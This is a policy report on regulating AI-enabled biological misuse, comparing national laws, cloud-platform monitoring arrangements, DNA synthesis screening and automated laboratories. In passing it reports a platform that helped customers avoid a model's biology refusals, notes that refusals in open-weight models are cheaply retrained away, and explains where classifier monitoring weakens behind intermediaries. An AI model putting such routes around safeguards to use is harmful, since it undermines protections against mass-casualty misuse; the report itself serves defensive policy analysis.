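South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The Act doesn't single out biological weapons, and its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties.

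Governments have found it easier to cooperate on testing than on rules. The British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in biology and other subjects before their release in late 2024. Two institutes that run the same test on the same model can compare methods, even if neither can act on the result.

Countries also work together in the older field of weapons control. The UK government says Britain has signed agreements with the United States and Japan on advanced life sciences and biological threats, and that it proposed and set up a G7 working group on bioweapons. Britain has also presented papers on AI risks to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials and equipment that could be used to make chemical or biological weapons.

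The Australia Group's members agree on common export control lists, which each country enforces through its own licences and penalties. Governments could agree on a capability threshold for AI models in the same way. A threshold would be harder to apply than a list, because a customs officer can check whether a machine is listed, but a model's measured biological ability depends on who tests it and how.

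### The jurisdictions compared

| Place | What a developer must do about biological misuse | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Nothing compulsory | CAISI, if the developer agrees | No penalty |
| California | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, and report incidents | Office of Emergency Services receives reports, attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
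| New York, from 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU | Assess the risk, keep it acceptable and report to the AI Office | AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or a recall |
| Britain | Nothing compulsory | AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | No penalty |
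| China | Pass a security assessment for public services, with biological weapons mainly in guidance | Cyberspace Administration | Warning, correction order or suspension |
| South Korea | Assess and reduce the risks of the largest models, with biology not named | Science ministry | Correction order, then a fine of up to 30 million won |

### One model in four places

Suppose Aster, an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue, trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and launches it in the United States, the EU, Britain and China in early 2027.

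Aster can reuse much of its paperwork. California, New York and the EU all ask for a framework and a report on the model, and a document detailed enough for the EU's AI Office should cover most of what the two states need. China's security assessment would need separate work because it covers different harms. Aster could launch in Britain without telling anyone, though it might invite the AI Security Institute to test the model first.

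Incident-reporting rules are less consistent. If someone used the model in a biological attack that killed several people and seriously injured 60, Aster would have 72 hours to tell New York, 10 days to tell the AI Office and 15 days to tell California. If lives were still in immediate danger, California's law would require Aster to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California can accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard in place of its own, but no such standard exists, and the provision doesn't cover European reports.

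Few of these duties conflict directly. Each government lets Aster choose its own biological limit, so a strict enough limit would satisfy all of them. Secrecy is more likely to cause trouble. If American reviewers found a biological weakness and classified the details, Aster might be unable to put them in the report it owes the AI Office. If Washington again kept foreign testers away from American models, Aster could also struggle to use European evaluators for the outside testing that the EU code normally requires.

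The gaps are larger. Aster's model raises novices' success rate by 12 percentage points, and no government in the table has decided whether that is too much. A smaller company could use 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that was just as good at biology. The EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk, but the model would fall below California's computing threshold, so the company could release the weights there without publishing a framework.

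Smaller attacks and near misses can also go unreported. An attack that killed five people would require a report to the AI Office, but probably not to California, whose threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Aster would not have to file an incident report in either place for an attempt that its classifiers blocked. California's incident-reporting rules also would not have required Anthropic to report the platform that redirected blocked biology requests.

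## Who is responsible when a model is offered through another company?

Several companies share the responsibility, and no law assigns all of it. The developer designs the model and most of its safeguards. A cloud platform may hold the only records of what customers ask, and the application's maker may be the only company that knows who is asking. European and American laws on catastrophic AI risks apply almost entirely to the developer, so whether anybody monitors requests the developer can't see often depends on private contracts.

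### One request, four companies

Suppose a scientist types a question about a virus into a literature-search application. The application's maker buys its AI from a reseller, the reseller buys from a cloud platform, and the platform runs a model from Aster, the hypothetical developer.

| Company | Knows the scientist? | Sees the question? | Can block it? | Whose account can it close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
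| Application maker | Usually, at least as a login | Yes | Yes | The scientist's |
| Reseller | Rarely | Only if requests pass through its systems | Only if requests pass through its systems | The application maker's |
| Cloud platform | Rarely | Yes, at least by automated means | Yes | The reseller's or application maker's |
| Aster | Rarely | Depends on its contract with the platform | Yes, through refusal training and any classifiers that the platform runs | Often nobody's, directly |

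If the scientist had gone straight to Aster's own service, Aster could have done all of this itself.

Refusal training is part of the model's weights, so it stays with the model wherever it runs. Classifiers and monitoring run outside the model, so somebody has to install them again on each new service. The Frontier Model Forum notes that both the model's developer and downstream developers can add these safeguards, but it doesn't assign the job to either.

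Offering a model through another company weakens monitoring more than other safeguards. Suppose the application has 5,000 users who each send 60 requests a month, and 20 of one user's requests look suspicious. On Aster's own service, that would be a third of the person's requests. The cloud platform sees one account with 300,000 requests, of which 1 in 15,000 looks suspicious. If it closes the account, it also cuts off 4,999 people who did nothing wrong. The application maker could solve much of this by attaching a stable code to each user's requests, so that the platform could tell users apart without learning their names.

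Relying on the application maker only works if it wants to help. In a case Anthropic described in September 2026, the developer of a platform for life scientists knew its customers well and used that knowledge to help them avoid refusals.

### How Amazon, Microsoft and Google divide the work

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service. It runs them in accounts that AWS owns and the models' developers can't enter. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company stores all traffic to Claude Fable for up to 30 days, searches it automatically for abuse, and may have its staff read what a classifier has flagged. For OpenAI's closed models, it stores only flagged traffic. If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the account holder (the reseller or the application maker in the example) and can suspend access if nobody replies.

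Anthropic originally wanted the records itself. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Developers had never seen this data with earlier models, and customers complained loudly. By November, AWS said in *Data retention* that it did not share customers' content with developers. In April, AWS had also reserved the right to share statistics from its classifiers with developers, but its November text on abuse detection omits this. That is a loss, because a developer could use such statistics to see how often its model attracts misuse without seeing anyone's prompts.

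A developer still has some control over a model on someone else's platform. Three days after the June launch, Anthropic asked AWS to cut off Fable 5 for every customer, citing a US export control directive. (The model later returned.)

Microsoft offers OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude on one platform, Foundry, under different arrangements. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself, filters requests as they arrive and monitors for abuse. In May 2026, it told customers that OpenAI did not receive their prompts. This arrangement does not guarantee that Microsoft's filters match the biology classifiers in ChatGPT. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that Anthropic remains the seller and operator of Claude even when the model runs on Microsoft's servers. Flagged content can go to Anthropic's safety staff. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) said that a big Dutch bank did not allow Claude on Foundry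 because of how the service handled data.

Google comes closest to applying a single rule to rival developers' models. It designates the strongest outside models on its Agent Platform, the successor to Vertex AI, as "Advanced AI". The label covers every version of Claude Fable and of OpenAI's Astra. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google keeps logs of all prompts and answers for these models for up to 30 days. Both Google and the developer run automated tools on the logs, and Google's staff can then question or suspend a customer.

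Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* also requires resellers to put equivalent duties into their customers' contracts and to give Google the right to enforce them. In the example, Google could then act against the application maker even though Google had sold the service to the reseller.

| Service and models | Who monitors | Does the developer see content? | What changes with no data retention |
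|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Claude Fable | AWS | No | Model unavailable, except to eligible customers |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | AWS | No | Eligible customers can have storage switched off |
| Foundry, OpenAI's models | Microsoft | No | No storage or human review for approved customers, though automated review may continue |
| Foundry, Claude Fable | Anthropic | Flagged content can reach its staff | Customer needs a separate subscription with storage, unless eligible for an exemption |
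| Google, "Advanced AI" models | Google and the developer's automated tools | Unclear for Fable | No 30-day logs for projects that the developer has approved |

The entry for Fable on Google is unclear because the two companies' documents conflict. Google tells customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the data stays in Google's cloud. Customers should not have to choose between two official answers to find out who can read their prompts.

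These arrangements already set a partial common minimum standard, at least for the strongest closed models. All three platforms have a 30-day limit. But AWS stores all traffic for one developer's models and only flagged traffic for another's, and a customer's exemption from storage doesn't always carry over from one service to another. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, a customer that OpenAI has exempted on its own service must seek approval again on Google's.

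### When customers want nothing stored

Many businesses ask for zero data retention, meaning that the provider deletes each prompt and answer after processing it. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives. Anthropic says in *Covered Models* that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to Fable customers who temporarily have zero data retention.

The provider can no longer compare requests over several weeks, which matters because an attacker would probably need a model's help repeatedly. Human review of flagged material can also be lost, and Microsoft warns that its abuse detection "may be less accurate" without it.

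The privacy objection to storing more data is serious. A hospital may be legally unable to let an AI developer see patient data, even if it has a suitable contract with its cloud platform. InfoQ reports that European companies also worry about American authorities demanding the records. Content that violates Anthropic's policy can be kept for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. A vaccine laboratory might reasonably fear that someone would steal its unpublished research from the stored data. Customers who object can stay with an older model or switch providers, so heavier monitoring may send some of them to a service that monitors less.

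OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed ways to monitor without reading customers' data. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule, but Anthropic announced a similar plan the next month.

Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act. (A variant uses OpenAI's storage, with encryption keys that only the customer holds.)

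Anthropic's version also lets customers keep the logs in their cloud accounts. Anthropic's systems search for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities, and send any flags to the customer. Anthropic's staff don't need to review them, according to the company's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

Alerting the customer should work well for a bank that wants to detect a rogue employee or a stolen password. It would work badly if the customer itself were misusing the model, because the alert would go to the people responsible. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering the temporary zero-retention option only to eligible organizations. But it also lets some products built on Claude offer the option to their own business customers, which puts another company between Anthropic and the user. OpenAI's design leaves the developer better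 able to act against a bad intermediary, though a category and a severity score are weak evidence for closing an account with thousands of users.

### Hosts of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model may have no contract with the company hosting it, and so no way to require logs, update a classifier or have an account closed. The host may then be the only company that can act on misuse, unless a company that builds applications on the hosted model cooperates.

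The large cloud providers nevertheless set looser requirements for open models. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the storage rule that applies to OpenAI's closed models, although it may still run automated abuse detection. Google Cloud turns off prompt logging for open models by default.

It is hard to justify monitoring an ability closely when the model's developer sells it but barely when a cloud platform offers an equivalent open-weight model. The best open-weight models now roughly match the general ability of the closed models that prompted the safeguards of 2025. Strict hosting rules might encourage customers with enough hardware to run the same model privately, where nobody would monitor them, but many users depend on a host.

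A host can also offer a version that someone has retrained to refuse less. In that case even the safeguards inside the model are gone, and the original developer's test results no longer describe what users are getting.

### What the law assigns to each company

The EU's AI Act requires a model's provider, normally the company that developed it and put it on the market, to assess and reduce systemic risk. A cloud platform that sells access to Aster's model doesn't become its provider merely by hosting it. Under the Act, the application maker is a downstream provider because it builds an AI system on another company's model, and an organization that uses the system in its work is a deployer. The heaviest duties for both apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring. A tool for searching the biology literature would not normally be classed as high-risk.

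The EU code of practice follows the same division. Samwald and colleagues state that its safety chapter applies to model providers and not to AI systems, though providers should consider the software that others may build with their models. They also consider it important for providers to cooperate with licensees and downstream companies, possibly through information-sharing agreements. Both points appear in the chapter's introductory recitals, not in its list of commitments. Aster must therefore monitor its model after release, but it may depend on a cloud platform for the evidence.

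A company that modifies a model can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this usually happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose Birch retrains an open-weight model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Under this test, Birch would become a provider only if its retraining used more than 10²⁵ operations. The test is a reasonable way to spot new abilities, but removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, so Birch could remove the main biological safeguard without taking on a provider's duties.

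California's and New York's laws place their main duties on large developers, and neither state extends those duties to a cloud platform, reseller or application maker just for offering someone else's model. California does, however, enforce a developer's own framework. If Aster's framework promised classifiers wherever its model was offered, Aster could face a lawsuit over a cloud service that lacked them, but not if the framework promised them only on Aster's own service.

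Courts could still apply ordinary negligence law after an attack, but a host would have little guidance beforehand about how much care was enough.

### Who should be liable?

Lawmakers could hold the developer liable no matter how its model reaches the user. The developer knows most about what the model can do, and it can refuse to sell through a platform that won't maintain its safeguards. Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable shows that a developer can impose a condition on several clouds at once. But a liable developer would want to see what customers were doing, and many customers object to that. For open-weight models, the developer would be liable for copies it couldn't see or recall. Some people would welcome that as a reason not to release dangerous weights, but it would do nothing about weights people have already downloaded.

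Making the host liable puts the duty on a company that can block a request or suspend an account. A few large cloud providers carry models from many developers, so a regulator could cover much of the market through them, including the open-weight models they host. However, hosts know less than developers about biology and each model's weaknesses. Some might block legitimate research to avoid liability, and small hosts in other countries might ignore the rule.

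Contracts are the quickest option and can divide the work in detail, as Google's terms for resellers do. They can also change quickly. In less than six months, Bedrock customers went from sharing their Fable data with Anthropic to keeping it within AWS, and no regulator had to approve either arrangement. An outsider who is harmed may also have no right to enforce the contract.

For closed models, the most workable division of responsibility is probably for the developer to supply and test the biological safeguards, the company running the service to keep them switched on, and the application maker to tell its users apart and respond to warnings about them. Contracts could settle the details, but the law would need to specify who is responsible when they don't. For open-weight models, the host would have to take on most of the developer's responsibilities, and it would need help because a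 company that rents out computing power has little reason to employ virologists.

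## How do AI safeguards fit with DNA synthesis screening and automated laboratories?

AI safeguards limit what a person can learn from a model, while DNA synthesis screening limits which DNA that person can buy. Screening can stop an attempt that a model's safeguards missed, but the two systems have developed almost separately. Screening is the older system, and suppliers and the US government took 17 years to move from a voluntary industry protocol to a national policy with penalties, which still doesn't cover every buyer. Rules are at a much earlier stage for laboratories where robots run experiments for remote customers.

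### Why check the material as well?

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND describes getting information from a model as "one small step" towards an attack. An attacker would still need to obtain materials, make the agent work and release it. A supplier can interrupt this process by refusing an order, regardless of where the buyer got the idea.

DNA synthesis screening is particularly useful for open-weight models. Guerra's team found that several of these models were about as capable as frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. Even without safeguards, many uses of the models' advice would still require physical DNA.

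Screening is probably a better backstop at the lower biological threshold, which concerns people with basic training, than at the upper one. RAND (2026) expects that cutting off materials and information could stop a lone individual, but a well-funded group or state programme could find ways around the restrictions.

### How a supplier checks an order

A customer orders synthetic DNA by sending the supplier its sequence. Software compares this with sequences of concern, which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also verifies the customer's identity and checks that they have a legitimate use for the material. Both checks are necessary because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order a sequence that would be alarming if another customer requested it.

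AI developers and DNA suppliers face the same dual-use problem, but suppliers have some advantages. They know where an order is going and can hold it for a few days to ask questions, whereas chatbot users expect an answer in seconds.

Traditional DNA screening checks whether an ordered sequence resembles those of organisms on a government list. It works less well for new designs, which AI is making easier to produce. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria and not people. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes a planned American shift "from resemblance to function", under which suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. This is a better standard but harder to meet, since biologists can't always tell what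 an unfamiliar sequence does.

### From a shared protocol to a national policy

DNA synthesis screening began in response to a series of warnings. Scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and in 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the purchase properly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also cites the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus from synthetic DNA.

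Some early proposals favored self-regulation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argued that regulations were slow to write and hard to change as technology advanced, but acknowledged that the voluntary measures were poorly coordinated. In 2009, leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a Harmonized Screening Protocol, which members commit to following.

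The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its own guidance in 2010, after receiving 22 responses to a public consultation on a draft, according to HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls it the first national government guidance of its kind. It recommended checking customers and comparing orders with official lists of dangerous agents. HHS revised the guidance in 2023 because the technology had advanced, but it remained voluntary.

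| Year | Measure | Who must follow it | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Industry consortium's protocol | Consortium members | Members' own commitment |
| 2010, revised 2023 | HHS guidance | Nobody | Nothing binding |
| 2024 | White House framework | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Funding condition, with suppliers largely vouching for themselves |
| 2026 | National policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Outside testing, loss of funding and fraud law |

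Under the 2024 framework, suppliers would screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) from April 2025. On 13 October 2026, the minimum would fall to 50, and suppliers would also have to look for dangerous functions and for related orders that together raised a concern. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed that deadline by 15 months.

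Suppliers were unsure which rules applied. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) treats Trump's order as having revoked the funding requirements. Ram, writing on 2 October 2026, still expected the stricter stage to begin on 13 October, and noted that the government had not issued its promised guidance.

This history is an encouraging precedent for AI, but progress was slow. The consortium's members committed to a common protocol at the start. AI developers have not gone that far, since none of the Frontier Model Forum's biology papers binds its members. Yet it still took another 17 years for the United States to have a policy that combined independent testing with penalties.

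Screening is also easier to standardize than AI safeguards, because two suppliers can run the same sequence through their software and compare the results. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* compared screening tools in this way, using one set of test sequences from NIST, the US standards agency. AI developers have no equivalent way to compare their assessments of uplift.

### What the November 2026 policy requires

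The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms:

- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
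- Suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified.
- They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

One researcher's violation can count against their university, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. It takes effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027.

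The biggest improvement is probably in verification. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to defeat their checks. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. AI developers, by contrast, can still write and grade their own tests and report that they passed.

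The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This resembles building a classifier into a downloadable model, except that a manufacturer has more control over a machine than a developer has over copied weights.

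*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing coverage in the journal Science, reported that biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objected that the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves shorter orders unscreened. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that many older benchtop machines remain in use, since the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. She also noted that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch.

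### The gap for privately funded buyers

A university scientist with a federal grant must order DNA from a certified supplier, but a start-up backed by private investors can buy the same sequence from any company, including one that doesn't screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding.

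Trump's 2025 order aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, but the new policy only encourages suppliers to screen all orders. Some will do so because running two systems is a nuisance. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and the policy's preamble notes that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip it. AI developers face the same substitution problem.

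Certification could even make the problem slightly worse. Federally funded buyers need to know which suppliers are certified, but a list of those suppliers also reveals which ones are not. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want policies to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. (They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that supports biosecurity projects.) A law covering every supplier would largely prevent information meant for honest buyers from helping dishonest ones.

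Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could become that law. Sponsors introduced the House bill on 31 August 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still with the Energy and Commerce Committee. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. They would have to reintroduce the legislation, because bills expire at the end of a Congress.

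NTI wants the combined bill to cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whoever the buyer is. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test screeners against designs made with AI, among other things. A statute would be harder to undo than the current policy, which a future president could revise.

*Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes a similar approach in the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. This Senate bill, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require every gene synthesis company with American customers to screen orders, and would use audits and adversarial testing to check the screening.

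Compulsory screening has unusually broad support. Life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials also backed the June 2026 open letter signed by AI executives and DNA suppliers, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Software costs probably would not exclude small suppliers, though, since AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free, open-source screening tools. Suppliers would still have to pay staff to check customers and follow up alerts.

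### Britain, the EU and the international standard

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal requirement for suppliers in the EU. The requirement would apply regardless of how a buyer funds its research, so it would avoid the main gap in the American policy.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets basic requirements for DNA synthesis screening in its standard ISO 20688-2. Companies in any country can follow it, and regulators can refer to it instead of writing their own technical rules. However, *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* found that gaps in existing guidelines and standards lead companies to assess risks inconsistently.

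Hopkins expects access to the American market could spread screening faster than diplomacy. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories will need certification, and may find it simpler to screen all its customers the same way. This would have little effect on suppliers that sell only in their home markets. Monrad and colleagues have set a goal for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Even if both targets are met, a determined buyer would still have some suppliers to try.

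### A flaw that suppliers fixed before publication

In October 2025, Science published a study of a weakness in DNA suppliers' screening software. Researchers had used AI to redesign proteins, and some of the resulting sequences got past the software in computer tests. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the study did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared. The Washington Times (2025) credits a Microsoft team with both finding and fixing the weakness.

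The repair is more instructive for harmonization than the flaw. The companies repaired their software before the researchers published, so the public learned about the problem after an attacker's best chance to exploit it had passed. The researchers could instead have published first and left each supplier to respond, or kept the result private and left other companies exposed. AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum share information about weaknesses for similar reasons.

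A fix only works where a supplier installs it, and new AI systems will probably expose further weaknesses. Monrad and colleagues think AI agents may already be capable enough to make many screening procedures inadequate unless they are updated further. They also think screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough. The Hindustan Times article points out that somebody has to pay for regular updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers use them. A certificate earned in 2027 would be weak evidence that a supplier's screening still worked in 2029 if nobody had tested its software since.

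### Who checks an experiment in a remote laboratory?

In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots carry out much of the work. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also uses the results of each experiment to choose the next one. Both make research faster and could reduce the need for practical skill, the lack of which has so far held back novices.

In an early example, OpenAI linked GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, the two companies tried out more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients. The cost of the ingredients for making a standard protein fell by about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and making a harmless protein more cheaply is very different from producing a pathogen. But the project does show AI improving physical experiments as well as answering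 questions about them.

Suppose a customer asks an agent built on Aster's model to design an experiment and send it to a remote laboratory. The laboratory then orders the DNA in its own name. Aster can see the conversation but may not know who the customer is. The laboratory knows who is paying but might see only a list of steps. The DNA supplier verifies the laboratory, which is a respectable business, and may never learn that the customer exists.

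US guidance partly addresses this problem. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, recommends that suppliers and vendors verify every recipient of material containing a sequence of concern, and that everyone involved keep records of transfers. If all three companies followed this advice, the supplier's checks would extend to the remote customer. However, the guidance is voluntary and covers transfers of material, so it might not apply to a customer who receives only data from a remote experiment.

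Checking the experiment is harder than checking the order. At a university, a review committee can check the experiment. Under a federal policy from July 2026, institutions with federal life sciences funding must review all their life sciences research for specified dangers and monitor some privately funded work, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. A private customer of a remote laboratory may have no such committee. The obvious alternative is for the laboratory's operator to ask the customer what the experiment is for, but the operator would need staff who could recognize a dangerous answer.

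AI companies can help by limiting what their agents do. The Frontier Model Forum has called for testing agents and biological tools together. But an agent built on an open-weight model could send a laboratory the same instructions without those limits, so the laboratory needs its own checks. Monrad and colleagues have started a programme on automated laboratories, contract research companies and suppliers of physical materials such as live pathogens. They also know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers, even though these machines can let users make DNA without ordering from a commercial supplier.

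### Accidents matter too

Most of these measures concern people who intend harm. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (GovAI, August 2026) argues that governments should pay more attention to accidents. AI is likely to help more people attempt advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. GovAI calls them "gray zone" actors, whose intentions are harmless or ambiguous but who work at the edge of normal oversight.

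A safeguard that screens only for malicious intent could miss people who have a real research project and answer every question honestly but have nowhere safe to do the work. GovAI therefore proposes that developers require proof that users meet biosafety standards before giving them access to models with high-risk biological abilities. It also wants insurers, funders and investors to consider those standards, and recommends a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI.

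GovAI proposes containment standards and stop conditions for self-driving laboratories. The stop conditions would halt an experiment until a person had reviewed it. They are especially practical because they don't depend on judging anyone's intentions. A laboratory could set them in advance, and they would apply equally to an attacker, a careless student and an AI agent that had misunderstood its instructions.

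GovAI presents biosafety as a foundation for other defenses, not a replacement for them. Containment rules do little to stop someone who wants to release a pathogen. Requiring formal safety certificates could also exclude small laboratories that are competent but can't afford them.

### Making the layers work together

RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (August 2026) sets out a strategy for events at least ten times the scale of Covid-19. Of its nine measures, three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of products and customers. Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs. The last three aim to deter attacks through early warning, tracing the attacker and responding quickly to an outbreak.

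Guerra considers today's safeguards "fragmented across companies, governments and countries". An attacker might consult several AI models and approach several suppliers, so each company would see only a small part of the activity. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarizes RAND's case for a central system that could combine these signals.

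Suppose 100,000 scientists use both Aster's model and one DNA supplier. Aster flags 200 of them and the supplier flags 500, with 20 people on both lists. Working separately, the two companies have 680 people to look into between them. If they could compare lists, they could start with the 20 who appear on both. A match would be a reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't prove wrongdoing. Most of those 20 would probably still be legitimate virologists, since people who study dangerous pathogens tend to ask about them and order parts of them.

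AI developers and suppliers could connect their systems in several ways:

- **Shared lists of concern.** AI developers could check an agent's designs against the list that NIST will maintain for suppliers. This would work best for biological design tools and agents that produce sequences, and less well for a conversation in ordinary language.
- **Records that travel with a design.** *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends screening metadata and audit logs before synthesis, which could tell a supplier how a customer had produced a sequence. Designs made with older or privately run tools might have no such record, so suppliers couldn't treat a missing one as suspicious by itself.
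- **Common customer checks.** A university biologist may now have to prove the same things to an AI company, a DNA supplier and a remote laboratory. One credential that all three accepted would save time and could include GovAI's proof of biosafety.
- **Warnings.** A developer that closed an account over suspected weapons work could alert suppliers or a central body, and a supplier could do the same after refusing an order.

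Shared lists are probably the easiest place to start, because they don't require companies to exchange information about customers. Shared warnings could be more valuable but raise much harder legal questions. The new American policy gives suppliers a way to report flagged orders to the authorities, but AI developers have no matching duty to report requests they block.

Privacy is one obstacle. A DNA order can reveal a company's unpublished research, and a conversation with a model can reveal even more. Many AI customers already refuse to let developers store their data. A central body could reduce the exposure by comparing encrypted customer identifiers and revealing only the matches, but this would fail whenever an application or a remote laboratory hid the person's identity. Tiered access to sensitive biological data, which Guerra also supports, has a similar drawback. Owens (2026) notes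 in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that restricting what is public could slow scientific progress.

Legal risk is another obstacle to sharing customer information. A company that shares a customer's details might breach a contract or a privacy law, and might also violate competition law if it shares them with a competitor. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for a safe harbor, a legal protection for DNA suppliers that share security information. Congress could extend this protection to AI developers and remote laboratories. It would need to cover warnings made in good faith but not careless ones, because a scientist wrongly placed on a shared list could lose access to models, DNA and laboratory services all at once. Scientists would also need a way to find out that they were listed and have mistakes corrected.

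## What could go wrong if every provider used the same safeguards?

If every provider used the same safeguards, one flaw could let hazardous requests through everywhere, and a researcher wrongly refused by one provider would be refused by the others too. Common rules could also end up as weak as the most reluctant participant wanted, or stay fixed while models changed. These objections apply mostly to identical safeguards and inflexible tests, and much less to a shared vocabulary.

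### One flaw in five places

Correlated failure happens when several safeguards fail together because they share a design, a data source or a supplier. Suppose five providers each build their own classifier, and each classifier independently has a 10% chance of having a certain serious flaw. The chance that none of them has it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so someone who can try all five finds a flawed one 41% of the time. If all five providers share one classifier, the chance of finding a flawed one falls to 10%, but the chance that all five are flawed rises from 1 in 100,000 to 10%.

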